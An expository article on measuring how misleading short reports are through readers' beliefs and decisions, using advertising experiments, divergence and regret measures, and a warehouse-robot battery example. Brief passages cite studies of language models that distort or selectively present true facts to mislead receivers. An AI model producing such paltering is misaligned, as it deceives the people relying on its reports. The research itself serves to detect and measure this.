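# Measuring how misleading a short report is by what its readers believe and decide

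## What it means to judge a report by its readers

A compressed report is a short message, such as the abstract of a scientific paper, the summary of a contract or the status line on a machine's screen, that stands in for a much larger body of information. Most people who rely on such a report never look at the material behind it, so they form their beliefs from the short version and act on them. A reviewer can judge the report by checking each sentence against the source. A reviewer can also give the report to people, ask what they now believe or would do, and compare their answers with those of people who read something else or nothing. The second method measures misleadingness, which is the extent to which a report causes or sustains false beliefs, or worse decisions, in its readers, whether or not any sentence in it is false.

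Advertising researchers worked out much of the method in the 1970s and early 1980s, because an advertisement can mislead people through what it implies. Summaries by language models (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) and reports that machines give of their own condition can mislead in the same way.

Suppose a warehouse robot records the charge, voltage and temperature of its battery every second. The record for the past hour shows that the battery is nearly full, but that its voltage drops and recovers each time the motors pull hard, a fault that can cut the power in the middle of a job. The operator on duty reads only a one-line report on her screen, "battery charge is normal". The report is true, but she concludes from it that the battery is in good order and sends the robot out.

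### What a short report leaves out

An hour of that record contains 10,800 numbers. If the screen can display only ten different lines, its designers had to sort every possible hour into ten groups, and an operator who reads a line learns only which group the hour belongs to. Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, use a smaller example. They wanted to translate into English the messages that artificial agents learn to send one another, which are lists of numbers with no obvious meaning. They imagine three shapes, one of them a hexagon, and two languages. One language has a name for each shape, while the other has only a word for shapes with few sides and a word for shapes with many, so its speakers cannot single out the hexagon.

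So leaving something out cannot count as a fault by itself. The Federal Trade Commission, the US agency that acts against deceptive advertising, does not treat every omission as deceptive, even where the missing information would have helped the buyer (FTC, 1983). Under its policy statement, an omission deceives when the rest of the message leads people to expect something that the missing fact would have ruled out. For instance, anyone who offers a product for sale implies that it is fit for its purpose, so a seller who doesn't disclose that it is unfit deceives the buyer without saying anything false. Similarly, the operator assumes that a line about the battery on her screen would mention a serious fault in the battery.

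Checking the report sentence by sentence will not catch this. The checker finds a claim about charge, looks up the charge, and passes the claim, but has no reason to look at voltage because no sentence mentions it. The same problem arises with longer reports. The FTC therefore commits to judging an advertisement as "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately", a phrase from a court ruling.

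*The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), a study of groups of language models that discuss news articles, examines the same problem using facts instead of sentences. Its evaluation prompt lists the separate facts of an article and then a subset of them, and the task is to judge whether the subset alone could give a reader a significantly wrong understanding of the event. According to the paper, the kind of fact that is lost matters as well as the number, because a text that keeps much of its content can still mislead if it loses its caveats or counterevidence. However, the yes-or-no labels come from that prompt, and nobody measured what readers believed, so the labels are better evidence that a subset of true facts can mislead than of how often this happens.

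A report can also mislead in ways other than omission. *JANUS* (2026), which tests how language models with a goal distort messages built on true facts, draws on long-standing research on human communicators. That research found that two equivalent descriptions of a situation can produce different judgments, and that the order of arguments and the precision of numbers affect how people interpret them. Researchers use the term "paltering" for creating a false impression with true statements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives the example of Bill Clinton's "There is no improper relationship", which used the present tense and invited listeners to believe there had never been one.

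Even a harmless-looking addition can mislead readers. In *Fooling Yourself*, Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge which of two possible states was the real one, and told them how likely each signal was in either state. Some signals were equally likely in both and so carried no information, but many participants, instead of ignoring them, revised their beliefs as if the two states had become equally likely. They did this most often when the uninformative signal was a clue in a story, less often when it was part of an abstract problem about urns, and almost never when an explicit no-information message replaced the clue. In simulations, these revisions made beliefs less accurate and delayed decisions. If the effect carries over to status reports, a true but irrelevant remark about the robot's new wheels could move an operator's beliefs back towards even odds after they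 had rightly begun to worry.

### False, uninformative and misleading

A false report contains a sentence that conflicts with the facts, but that alone tells us little about the report's effects. A screen that shows a charge of 98 percent when the charge is 97 percent is wrong, but the error will not harm any operator. In *Identifying Misleading Advertising*, Russo, Metcalf and Stephens (1981) separate misleadingness from fraud and falsity. They point out that a false claim harms nobody who does not believe it, and that a claim can do great harm even when it is true if it produces a false belief.

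An uninformative report leaves its readers no better informed. "Battery check complete" would do this to an operator who had no idea what the check had found. She would still be ignorant, but not mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with one person who does not know the capital of Estonia and another who is sure that it is Riga. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan counted keeping someone ignorant as a form of deception in 1977, but critics reply that the person has acquired no false belief. The difference between ignorance and error matters to someone who designs reports because an operator who is aware that she doesn't know the result can look it up in the record, which she probably wouldn't do if she thought she knew it.

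A report is misleading if it causes readers to form a false belief or keep one they already had. Suppose the operator came on shift assuming that the battery was sound, and would have opened the record if the screen had been blank. The line about charge gave her no new belief, but it kept her from opening the record and correcting the old one. *An Empirical Procedure to Evaluate Misinformation Rejection and Deception in Mediated Communication* (Paquin, Boudewyns and colleagues, 2021) treats beliefs as probabilities, so a message misleads even if it only weakens a true belief. In the study, people with obesity saw a website for an invented weight-loss drug that worked only together with a diet. When the headline left out the diet, readers agreed slightly less firmly that a diet was necessary (5.12 on a six-point scale, against 5.47 for an accurate headline), even though a footnote on the same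 page stated the requirement.

A report can mislead its readers even if nobody meant harm. Paquin and colleagues reserve "deceive" for a source who does not believe the claim but intends the reader to believe it. A source can "mislead" just by representing something false as true and being believed for that reason. Russo and colleagues leave out intent because it may have no bearing on the harm and is hard to prove. The robot's status line follows a fixed rule about charge, which its designers may have written before anybody knew of the voltage fault. The operator makes the same mistake she would have made if they had meant to fool her.

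Whether a report misleads depends on who reads it. The FTC asks how a reasonable member of the intended audience would take a message, and does not hold a seller responsible for every odd reading, such as the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. A battery engineer may read "charge" as charge and nothing more, so a line that misleads the operator may not mislead the engineer. A text-based definition handles such differences between readers less easily. *RCMN* (2026), a scheme for classifying misleading public messages, defines misleadingness as the gap between the interpretation that a message encourages and the one that evidence and context warrant. An analyst can apply this definition without recruiting readers, but must then decide what the message encourages, and someone who has just studied the source is likely to find it hard to read the message as a newcomer would.

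### Four standards of comparison

Finding that operators hold a false belief does not show that the report gave it to them. For that a tester needs a reference condition, meaning a group or standard to set beside the report's readers. Suppose engineers have run many batteries with this fault, and 30 percent of them failed during a job. The tester then asks four groups of operators how likely the battery is to fail on the next job, and obtains these averages, which are invented for the example:

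| What the group reads | Average estimate of failure |
|---|---|
| The report: "battery charge is normal" | 5% |
| Nothing | 15% |
| A corrected report: "battery charge is normal, voltage is unstable" | 28% |
| The full record | 20% |

The belief gap is the difference between what the report's readers believe and what the chosen standard supports. It is 25 points when the standard is the known truth. This comparison shows whether readers are wrong and by how much, but not why, since they may have held the mistaken belief before reading the report.

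The no-report condition shows whether the report changed anything. Operators without the report relied on general experience and estimated 15 percent, so the report moved its readers 10 points further from the truth. If both groups had estimated 15 percent, this comparison would not have counted the report as misleading, even if the report had kept readers from correcting an error they already had.

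In the corrected-report condition, people read the same text with only the suspect part changed. This measures how much of the error disappears when that part is corrected, here 23 points. Russo and colleagues defend the design as ordinary experimental practice, in which only the thing being studied changes.

The full-source condition measures what people would have believed if they had read everything the report was made from. The gap between the report's readers and this group is 15 points, smaller than the gap between the report's readers and the truth, because readers of the full record make mistakes too. Some of them missed the voltage dips among 10,800 numbers. Experiments give good reason to expect such mistakes. Paquin and colleagues found that, of the people who saw the accurate version of the drug website, 29.5 percent remembered a claim that the drug works with any diet and 15.1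 percent remembered a claim that nothing else was needed, though neither claim was on the site. Russo and colleagues tested ten corrected advertisements and found that, on average, half of the answers were still wrong in the advertiser's favour. Where the truth is known, a tester should therefore measure both the report's readers and the full-source group against it.

The tester should randomly assign what each person reads. This spreads earlier knowledge and mistakes roughly evenly across the groups, so a difference too large for chance to explain can be attributed to the reading. As Paquin and colleagues note, such a comparison can show that a message misled some of its readers without identifying which ones.

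### Beliefs and decisions

A tester can also ask what readers would do. The FTC counts a misrepresentation or omission as deceptive only if it is likely to affect a consumer's conduct or choice. The corresponding measure is decision regret, the expected loss from choosing based on the report's evidence rather than the full evidence.

Suppose fetching a stranded robot costs $1,000 and holding it back for a new battery costs $100. The operator should then hold it back whenever the chance of failure exceeds 10 percent, which is her decision threshold. Readers of the report put the chance at 5 percent, so they send the robot out. The true chance is 30 percent, so sending it out has an expected cost of $300. Holding it back would have cost $100, and the regret is the $200 difference.

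The size of the error in readers' beliefs does not determine whether they make the wrong decision. If the report had led readers to put the chance at 12 percent, they would have been off by 18 points but would still have held the robot back, so their regret would have been zero. If the true chance were 11 percent and readers put it at 9, an error of only two points would reverse their decision, though this would cost just $10.

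Andreas and colleagues give a stronger example of the disagreement, using three shapes. A listener must pull a lever marked "large" or "small" according to the size of the shape the speaker has in mind. The few-sided shape and the hexagon are large, and the other many-sided shape is small. A translator who can say only "few" or "many", and who cares about the listener's beliefs, will translate "hexagon" as "many". That leaves the listener unsure which lever to pull. Only "few" guarantees that the listener pulls the right lever, and it does so by making the listener believe that the speaker means the few-sided shape.

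They chose to match beliefs because they wanted people to understand the agents as well as work with them. They proved that, in idealised games, if a translation leaves the listener with nearly the same beliefs as the original message, a listener who always takes the best action for those beliefs will earn nearly the same reward. Human readers are not perfectly rational, as the proof assumes, and the proof does not show that a listener who acts well has true beliefs. For example, a tester who recorded only the choice of lever would give the word "few" full marks.

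## Formal measures of false belief and of loss from decisions

To compare the operator's belief with the belief that the full record supports, a tester needs a numerical measure of the distance between two beliefs. Andreas and colleagues had to construct one to translate between English and the lists of numbers that artificial agents use as messages. Translation software normally learns from pairs of sentences that mean the same thing in two languages, and no such pairs existed for them to use. They defined a message's meaning as the belief it induces in a listener, and a good translation as one that induces nearly the same belief.

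### The distance between two beliefs

In their setting, a speaker and a listener each see part of the world. Write x for what the speaker sees, y for what the listener sees and z for the message. The listener knows how often speakers send z in each situation, written p(z | x), and how often each pair of situations occurs, written p(x, y). When the message arrives, she uses Bayes's rule to work out how likely each x is:

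β(x | z, y) = p(z | x) p(x, y) / Σ p(z | w) p(w, y)

The sum runs over every situation w the speaker might have been in. The result, β, is the listener's belief, a list with one probability for each possible x.

To compare the belief β that follows the original message with the belief β′ that follows a candidate translation, they use the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

KL(β ‖ β′) = Σ β(x) ln [β(x) / β′(x)]

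The divergence is zero when the two beliefs agree and grows as they move apart. It is measured in nats when natural logarithms are used. The order of the two beliefs matters because the first supplies the weights. The divergence is large if the second belief gives little probability to something likely under the first, and infinite if the second gives zero probability to something possible under the first.

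The score of a translation z′ for a message z is the expected divergence:

q(z, z′) = E[ KL( β(z, Y) ‖ β(z′, Y) ) ]

Here E is an average over situations, and Y is capitalized because the listener's observation varies between situations. A situation counts for more if it is common and speakers of both languages would be likely to use these messages in it. The best translation is the z′ with the lowest q. A more conventional method would pick the phrase that people use most often in the same situations, but that phrase may be useless. If operators write "all fine" in nearly every logbook entry, "all fine" would become the translation of almost any message from the machine.

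The formula allows z to be any length, so a tester can let z be the full record and z′ the compressed report. Then q measures how far the report's readers are from what the record supports.

In the shapes example, the word to translate is "hexagon" and the right lever is "large". The listener makes no observations of her own, so we need to compute only one belief for each word. Suppose the three shapes are equally common and she guesses when she has no reason to prefer either lever.

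| Translation of "hexagon" | Belief in few-sided shape, hexagon, other | Divergence from the truth | Chance of the right lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| "many" | 0, ½, ½ | 0.69 nats | ½ |
| "few" | 1, 0, 0 | infinite | 1 |

"Many" scores better on a belief measure, but "few" scores better on a decision measure. Choosing "few" works only as long as the task stays the same. If the listener had to fetch the shape itself, "few" would send her to the wrong one every time, while "many" would give her an even chance of finding the right one.

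### How much reward a false belief can cost

In Proposition 1, Andreas and colleagues give an upper limit on the reward that a listener can lose through translation in games with rewards between 0 and 1. If no translation has a divergence above D, a rational listener who hears the translations earns, on average, at most √(2D) less than one who understands the original messages.

The proof uses a second distance between beliefs, the total variation δ, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two beliefs give to the same event. By Pinsker's inequality, the divergence D is at least 2δ², so δ is at most √(D/2). Jensen's inequality extends this bound to averages over situations. The expected value of any quantity between 0 and 1 changes by at most δ when one belief replaces the other.

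The action that the original listener would choose has an expected reward at most δ lower under the second listener's belief than under the original belief. The second listener chooses the action with the highest expected reward under her own belief, so by that belief her action is at least as good. Its expected reward is at most δ lower under the original belief than under hers. The total loss is therefore at most 2δ, which is at most √(2D).

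The argument covers a single message followed by a single action, with a reward that depends only on what the two players see and what the listener does. The published proof bounds δ by averaging over the listener's observations that tend to accompany the two messages, but it averages rewards over all her observations. The two averages agree if the listener's observations are unrelated to the messages, as they are for an operator who sees only the screen.

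The most important assumption is that the listener is rational, meaning that she knows how speakers use each message, updates her belief by Bayes's rule, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Andreas and colleagues call this a fairly weak requirement, because she only has to do as well as possible with a given speaker, and they expect a well-trained agent to come close. The requirement is much stronger for an operator who has never read the rule that generates her status line.

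### The battery report in numbers

Suppose that anyone who took in everything in the full record would put the chance of failure at 0.30, and that readers of "battery charge is normal" put it at 0.05. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example uses new losses of 100 units for a failure and 20 units for recalling the robot for a fresh battery, whether or not the old one would have failed. The decision threshold is 20/100, or 0.20.

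A reader of the full record recalls the robot and takes a loss of 20. Readers of the report send it out, expecting a loss of 0.05 × 100 = 5, but the expected loss given the full evidence is 0.30 × 100 = 30. The decision regret is 30 − 20 = 10.

The divergence between the two beliefs is

0.30 ln(0.30/0.05) + 0.70 ln(0.70/0.95) = 0.538 − 0.214 ≈ 0.32 nats

and the bound is √(2 × 0.324) ≈ 0.80. Proposition 1 needs rewards between 0 and 1, so the costs must be divided by 100, which makes the regret 0.10. The bound is eight times the actual loss.

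Part of the slack comes from Pinsker's inequality. The two beliefs differ by 25 percentage points, so δ is 0.25 and 2δ is 0.50. The inequality gives only δ ≤ 0.40, which raises the bound to 0.80.

The rest arises because the proof allows for a loss of δ twice. Recalling the robot gives a loss of 20 under either belief, so the first allowance goes unused. Sending it out appears to give a loss of 5 but really gives 30, and this difference of 25 uses all of the second allowance. The readers chose to send the robot out because the loss appeared to be 15 less than from recalling it, so their regret is 25 − 15 = 10.

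A bound that holds for every possible decision will be loose for most of them, but this one is loose even for the worst. Under the costs that would hurt these readers most, their loss could not exceed about 0.26 on the same scale. To guarantee a regret below 0.10 from the bound alone, a tester would need a divergence of 0.005 nats, which requires readers' estimates to be within about 0.04 of 0.30, although any estimate above 0.20 would lead them to recall the robot. In the shapes example, the bound for "many" is 1.18, which is more than the largest possible reward, so it gives no information about the loss.

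Proposition 1 therefore gives a reason to care about beliefs, since it shows that a close enough match protects every decision a rational reader might face. But it is a poor measuring tool, and a tester who knows the losses should calculate the regret directly.

The divergence is also difficult to use in practice. If even one operator answers that the battery has no chance of failing, her divergence from the full record is infinite, and so is the group's average. Squaring the gap between an operator's probability and the full record's avoids this, giving 0.0625 for readers who answer 5 percent and 0.09 for a reader who answers zero.

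### Readers who are not ideal

Real readers can lose a great deal when a message is shortened, even if it keeps all the information that matters and an ideal reader would lose nothing. In *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) study language models that pass messages to one another. They prove that for any degree of compression, there is a task and a limited reader for which the compressed message keeps everything relevant, yet the reader gets nearly half its answers wrong. The same reader makes no errors with the raw material, but it cannot use the information in its compressed form.

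The proof shows only that such a case exists, but the experiments found large effects in both directions. In a benchmark on finding relevant code, a small model identified both the right item and the right action 63 percent of the time without help, 29 percent with the full context, and 78 percent with a short message from a larger model. In a benchmark on using software tools, the figures were 89, 90 and 65 percent. So a limited reader can do worse with the full source than with no help, and can do worse with a short message than with either. These readers were language models, so the effects may not be the same size in people.

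Xie and colleagues divide the loss into three parts: useful information left out of the message, information in the message that the reader does not absorb, and information the reader absorbs but does not act on correctly. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar division for charts and measures each part by how much worse it makes a decision.

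Their worked example resembles the battery case. Someone must decide whether to salt a car park before a possible frost. The penalty is 100 points for leaving it unsalted on a freezing night and 10 for salting it needlessly. The expected low temperature is always 5°C, but the uncertainty around it varies, so the chance of frost ranges from under 1 percent to about 16 percent. Without a forecast, a rational decision maker knows only that frost comes on about 8 percent of nights, so she never salts and loses 7.96 points on average. A chart that displays the uncertainty lets her salt on the riskier nights and reduces her average loss to 5.69. A chart of the expected temperature alone is correct every night, but it leaves her loss at 7.96 because it omits all the information that would help her decide.

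Wu and colleagues call the difference between the two charts information loss, and an experimenter can compute it before recruiting anyone. Belief loss is the further loss when people fail to tell apart situations that the chart distinguishes. Optimisation loss is the loss when they can tell the situations apart but respond badly. To separate these two, Wu and colleagues calculate how well a rational agent would do if she saw only the participants' answers. If she would do well, the participants extracted the information but misused it. This method is imprecise when there are only two possible actions, because many different beliefs lead to the same choice, so they suggest asking participants for their beliefs as well.

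This matters for the battery report because different losses need different fixes. Suppose an ideal operator, who knows that the line covers only the charge, would put the probability at 0.05. If real operators put it at 0.01 because they think the line covers the whole battery, a label explaining the line's scope might raise their estimate to 0.05. Such a label won't raise it to 0.30, because the line contains no information about voltage.

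A rational receiver also knows the sender's habits and corrects for them. *Truth and Deception*, by Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026), models this with a sender who wants to be thought well of, such as a manager reporting to investors. The sender incurs one penalty for departing from the message that the language prescribes, and another for the squared gap between the receiver's estimate and the sender's own. A receiver who expects exaggeration will discount it, so she can reach an accurate estimate from an exaggerated message and be misled by a literally true one.

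In this model, a heavier penalty for untruth reduces exaggeration but makes the reports less informative, because the sender has to pass on the inaccuracies of the prescribed wording. A heavier penalty for deception makes the reports more informative but also more exaggerated, though the receiver can predict the exaggeration. Checking each sentence for literal truth could therefore make reports worse at conveying the facts, at least to readers who know how to discount exaggeration. The result holds for one kind of equilibrium, with normally distributed uncertainty, and provides little evidence about readers who take every line at face value.

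Other measures also assume a rational listener, including belief misalignment, the metric that *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) uses to score dialogue. Testers who want to know whether a report misleads people must at some point replace the ideal β with beliefs that people actually state.

### The best possible report of the same length

Any short report has to leave something out, so a fair test measures how much better another report of the same length could have done.

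Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, defines a message as deceptive if the sender could have sent another that would have brought the receiver's beliefs nearer the truth. More exactly, the beliefs induced by the deceptive message must be a mixture of the beliefs that the other message would induce and some belief that gives the truth no probability. Suppose a battery has a voltage fault, and an ideal operator who reads "battery charge is normal" gives a probability of 1/6 to a fault and 5/6 to a sound battery. Reading "battery voltage is unstable" instead would have raised the 1/6 to 1. Her belief is a mixture of that correct belief and the false belief that the battery is sound, so the message about charge meets the definition. Sobel describes deception informally as deliberate, but his formal definition contains no term for intent.

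He calls a message damaging if another available message would have led the receiver to a better choice. Deception need not cause damage, because a false belief may leave the choice unchanged, and he proves that the two occur together only for certain kinds of payoff or under a stricter definition of deception. He considers the FTC's standard a test of damage because it requires an effect on what the consumer does.

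Sobel considers using the receiver's beliefs before the message as the standard instead, and sees two shortcomings. A message could count as deceptive even if it had no influence on beliefs, and in some situations the sender could not avoid sending a deceptive one. The two standards also give different results for a partial disclosure that improves on the receiver's earlier beliefs. If the sender could have disclosed everything, such a disclosure is deceptive by Sobel's definition but not by the alternative. It would not count as misleading in a comparison with the no-report condition either.

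However, his definition places no limit on length, and length is hard to define. "Battery voltage is unstable" and "battery charge is normal" both have four words. With hindsight, a tester can nearly always find a short sentence that would have been better for the case at hand, but a screen that can display whichever sentence suits the case needs a larger stock of lines. Testers should therefore compare rules that choose among the same number of possible lines, and judge them over all the cases the screen has to cover.

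Whitmeyer (2026), in *Bins*, fixes the number of messages and asks which summaries cannot be improved, meaning that no other summary with as few messages is at least as good for every decision and better for some. Limiting the number of messages forces some loss of information, but he shows that many forms of loss can be avoided without adding a message. In a summary that cannot be improved without adding a message, if two beliefs share a message, every belief between them shares it too.

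In an invented example, 75 of every 100 jobs start with a sound battery that never fails, 15 with a voltage fault that causes failure 30 percent of the time, and 10 with a low charge that causes failure 60 percent of the time. The screen has two possible lines, and an ideal operator knows these frequencies. The table gives her average divergence from the full record and her average regret per job for recall costs of 20 and 50, with the cost of a failure still 100.

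| The two possible lines | Divergence (nats) | Regret, recall costs 20 | Regret, recall costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 0.177 | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| Voltage steady / voltage unstable | 0.150 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Charge normal / charge low | 0.087 | 1.5 | 0 |
| No fault or low charge / fault or low charge | 0.011 | 0 | 1.0 |

No two-line report can bring the divergence below 0.011, because two lines cannot separate three conditions. The report about charge has a divergence of 0.087, so a better report of the same length could have avoided 0.076 of it. It is reasonable to count only that 0.076 as misleading, since the other 0.011 is due to the report's length. Neither Sobel nor Whitmeyer proposes this subtraction, which is an inference from combining their work.

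The report about voltage groups sound batteries with low ones, although batteries with a voltage fault lie between them in risk. This breaks Whitmeyer's rule, and the report about charge is at least as good for every decision that depends on the chance of failure. (His theorem assumes a smooth spread of beliefs, and here there are only three values, but one can check the comparison directly.) The last two reports are harder to rank. The final one is better when a recall costs 20, but its reader assigns a 42 percent chance of failure to both faulty and low batteries, so when a recall costs 50 she wrongly sends out the low ones.

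If only one decision matters, the same-length comparison is almost trivial. A report with as many lines as there are actions can name the best action each time, and a reader who follows it has no regret, so all of the tested report's regret was avoidable. The comparison is more informative for beliefs, or when a tester averages regret over many decisions.

*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) uses a different benchmark to test language models that advise a receiver whose interests differ from their own. It compares the receiver's squared error with the error under full disclosure, under messages that carry no information, and under the best communication that theory allows between parties with those interests. The third is an achievable standard between the other two, though conflicting interests, rather than length, limit what can be communicated.

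Nobody can calculate the best possible report for human readers, because people may be unable to use a message that is ideal in theory. Wu and colleagues compare each chart with the best of those they test, and a tester can do the same with reports. If another report of the same length leaves readers with a smaller loss, the difference in loss was avoidable. The avoidable loss may be larger, since someone might write a better report still.

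Automatic translation provides evidence that much lost meaning is avoidable in practice. Cohn-Gordon and Goodman (2019), in *Lost in Machine Translation*, found that software translated both "I cut my finger" and "I cut my finger off" into the same French sentence, although French, like most languages, can express the distinction. Their method favours translations from which a second model could recover the original. On 750 news sentences, it raised a score for recovering the original from 43.4 to 47.3 and also slightly improved the translations. But preserving a distinction sometimes required an extra word. One version added "jetzt" ("now") to separate "He is wearing glasses" from "He wears glasses" in German, so these gains are not evidence about reports of strictly equal length.

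### When averages hide the error

In the example with 100 jobs, the line "charge normal" appears on 90, and about 5 percent of those end in failure. An operator who answers "5 percent" whenever she sees the line is what forecasters call perfectly calibrated, because failures happen as often as she expects. But 75 of the 90 batteries have no chance of failing, and the other 15 have a 30 percent chance. Her estimate is therefore 25 points too low whenever there is a fault, yet a tester who averaged over all the jobs would find no error in her beliefs.

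Sobel makes the same point about rational receivers. They are not deceived on average, but in some states of the world the message leads them to a worse decision than another message would have. They may know this and still prefer the message to silence. Compared with a blank screen, the line about charge reduces the operator's average regret from 5.5 to 1.5, but she still loses 10 on each faulty battery. A tester should therefore report results for the dangerous cases separately.

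Averaging over readers can similarly hide errors. Suppose the full record supports 0.30, and half of the report's readers believe 0.05 while the other half believe 0.55. Their average belief is 0.30, so the belief gap between the averages is zero, but every reader is wrong by 25 points. With the original costs, the first half send the robot out and have a regret of 10, while the second half recall it and have none. The average regret is therefore 5, although a single reader who held the average belief would have recalled the robot and had no regret.

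The remedy is to calculate each reader's divergence or regret first and then average the results. The divergences here are 0.32 and 0.13 nats, which average 0.23. Because divergence is a convex function of the reader's belief, the average divergence is never smaller than the divergence of the average belief.

*Prospective Interpretation Risk* (2026) models how a sender should choose a message for an uncertain receiver. It points out that the risk of misinterpretation can vary widely between receivers even when the same message is best for all of them. Knowing who is reading therefore has value only if it changes which message the sender should choose.

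Readers' answers also vary because people estimate roughly and some misread the question, so even readers of the full record will disagree with one another. If half of them answered 0.25 and half 0.35, their average divergence would be about 0.006 nats. The tester should compare the report's 0.23 with that figure instead of with zero.

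## Advertising experiments: comparison with a corrected message or none

When readers of a report hold a false belief, a tester needs to know whether the report caused it or they already held it. Russo and colleagues separated these two cases in an experiment published in 1981, using magazine advertisements as the short reports. Companies and regulators later argued over the same comparisons in court.

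The experiment measures what people believe because its designers were concerned with misleadingness rather than fraud or falsity. Their invented radio commercial for "Eradicold" pills shows how an advertisement can mislead without stating anything false. The announcer asks whether listeners are tired of winter sniffles, urges them to get through a whole winter without colds, then tells them to take the pills as directed. He never claims that the pills prevent colds, but most listeners would conclude that they do.

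### Ten advertisements, three conditions

Russo and colleagues took ten advertisements from popular magazines published from 1975 to 1978. Each contained a claim, stated or implied, that they could show to be false, and each could be corrected without weakening its honest selling points. They replaced the misleading part with a typed revision. Because this made the corrected versions look cut and pasted, they also retyped parts of the originals without changing the words. For four of the advertisements, they also showed some people an untouched copy, and found that the retyping made no significant difference to false beliefs.

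The researchers recruited 100 members of parents', church and women's organisations in and around Chicago. One declined because her husband worked in advertising, and they dropped 17 others who had trouble reading four or more of the advertisements, leaving 82. The average participant was a woman of 39 with some college education and an above-average income, so the percentages may not hold for other audiences.

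The researchers divided the 82 people into four groups, and each group saw seven or eight of the ten advertisements, some original and some corrected. One group, for example, saw the original advertisement for Tang (a breakfast drink), the corrected one for a Chevrolet, and none for Fleischmann's margarine, though its members still answered the questions about margarine. This counterbalancing meant that no single group supplied all the answers for any condition. The comparison for any one advertisement was still between different groups, however, and the researchers had balanced the groups by hand, as far as their schedule allowed, instead of assigning people at random. The groups did not differ significantly in income, education, age, occupation or number of children, but they could have differed in other ways.

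Participants looked at each advertisement on a slide for 30 to 90 seconds. They then answered a simple factual question and said whether they were now more likely to buy the product. A correct answer to the factual question earned a ten-cent bonus. The questions about false beliefs came only after the last slide, and a few extra advertisements helped hide the purpose of the study. People rarely study a magazine advertisement this closely, so the results describe attentive readers.

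The researchers counted a wrong answer against an advertisement only if the error favored the seller. For example, a medium-sized banana has 101 calories, but an advertisement for Dole bananas gave the figure as about 85. The researchers accepted 100 or 101 as correct and coded anything lower as "misleadingly false", because that error helps to sell bananas at the buyer's expense. They coded anything higher as "correctably false", because the seller loses sales from that error and so has a reason to correct it.

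This rule needs adapting for a report with no seller. A tester of the battery line should record both underestimates and overestimates of the chance of failure. Underestimates send faulty robots out, but if the tester counted only those, a line that frightened operators into recalling sound robots would get a perfect score, and nobody would profit from correcting the error.

### Why a common false belief is not enough

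The simplest test would be to call an advertisement misleading if many of its readers believe something false. An advertisement for Nature Valley granola bars called them "wholesome", a word that a proposed FTC rule would have reserved for foods that met a minimum nutritional standard. Readers thought that a bar supplied, on average, 32 percent of the recommended daily allowance of eight main nutrients. The true figure was 2 percent, and 82 percent of readers gave a misleadingly false answer.

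But people who had not seen the advertisement put the figure at 28 percent, and 87 percent of them gave a misleadingly false answer, so the advertisement had not made the false belief more common. Russo and colleagues suggest that the bars benefited from the healthy image of granola cereal.

Gardner and Barbour used the simpler test in a 1980 study of four tyre advertisements. They found that readers' estimates of the price were wrong by 26 percent on average, and concluded that the advertisements were misleading. Without a comparison group, they couldn't tell whether readers had learned the wrong prices from the advertisements or already believed them.

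### Comparison with people who saw no advertisement

An advertisement has what Russo and colleagues call incremental misleadingness if a false belief is more common among people who saw it than among people who did not (the no-report condition). The banana advertisement is a clear case. Of its readers, 92 percent gave too low a figure, against 44 percent of people who had not seen it. Half of the readers (13 of 26) answered exactly 85, the number in the advertisement, but only one of the 36 others did, a difference that is hard to explain except by the advertisement.

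The advertisement for the Chevrolet Nova also met this standard. It showed a car with striped tyres, wheel covers and side mouldings above a price of $3,823, and disclosed in smaller text that those extras cost another $125. Of the people who saw it, 65 percent gave a misleadingly false answer about the price, compared with none of the 17 people who had not seen it.

The table shows the percentage of misleadingly false answers for all ten products. An asterisk marks a percentage that the researchers reported as significantly different from that for the original advertisement.

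| Product | Original | No advertisement | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dole bananas | 92 | 44* | 20* |
| Chevrolet Nova | 65 | 0* | 16* |
| Carlton cigarettes | 92 | 94 | 40* |
| Diet Imperial margarine | 100 | 85 | 24* |
| Nature Valley granola bars | 82 | 87 | 56* |
| Tang breakfast drink | 40 | 39 | 12* |
| Kellogg's cereal | 88 | 60 | 92 |
| Mudd acne treatment | 82 | 61 | 74 |
| Cheerios | 68 | 60 | 69 |
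| Fleischmann's margarine | 94 | 88 | 95 |

Only the banana and car advertisements significantly increased false belief. Each gave a specific number, on which people probably had no firm opinion beforehand. For several of the others, including the cigarettes and both margarines, nearly everyone was already wrong, so the advertisement could mislead few more people. The Kellogg's result is less clear, because readers of that advertisement were wrong 28 percentage points more often than people who had not seen it, but with groups of 17 and 20 people the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.07).

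### Comparison with people who saw a corrected advertisement

An advertiser may find it cheaper to use an existing false belief than to create one. Carlton, a cigarette brand with about 1 mg of tar, printed a list of rival "low tar" brands in which the lowest figure was 5 mg. The list left out several brands with less than 5 mg, including Now, which also had 1 mg. When asked about the brand with the second-lowest tar, 92 percent of people who had seen the advertisement said it had more than 1 mg, as did 94 percent of people who had not. Comparing the two groups therefore gives no evidence that the advertisement was misleading.

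The corrected version listed the brands that were lowest. Forty percent of the people who saw it gave a misleadingly false answer, and the average estimate fell from 4.5 mg to 1.9 mg. Russo and colleagues call this exploitive misleadingness, in which an advertisement doesn't make a false belief more common but relies on it to sell the product. In all, six advertisements produced more false belief than their corrected versions. Two of them were the banana and car advertisements, so the new comparison identified four that the old one had missed.

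The case most like the battery report is Diet Imperial, a margarine diluted with water, which halved its calories but made it unsuitable for baking. The advertisement did not mention baking. Among people who had not seen the advertisement, 85 percent falsely believed that they could use the product in cooking, and all 20 people who read it believed this. When the researchers added "Do not use in baking", the figure fell to 24 percent. An operator who assumes that a battery is sound and then reads only about its charge is in the same position as those 20 readers.

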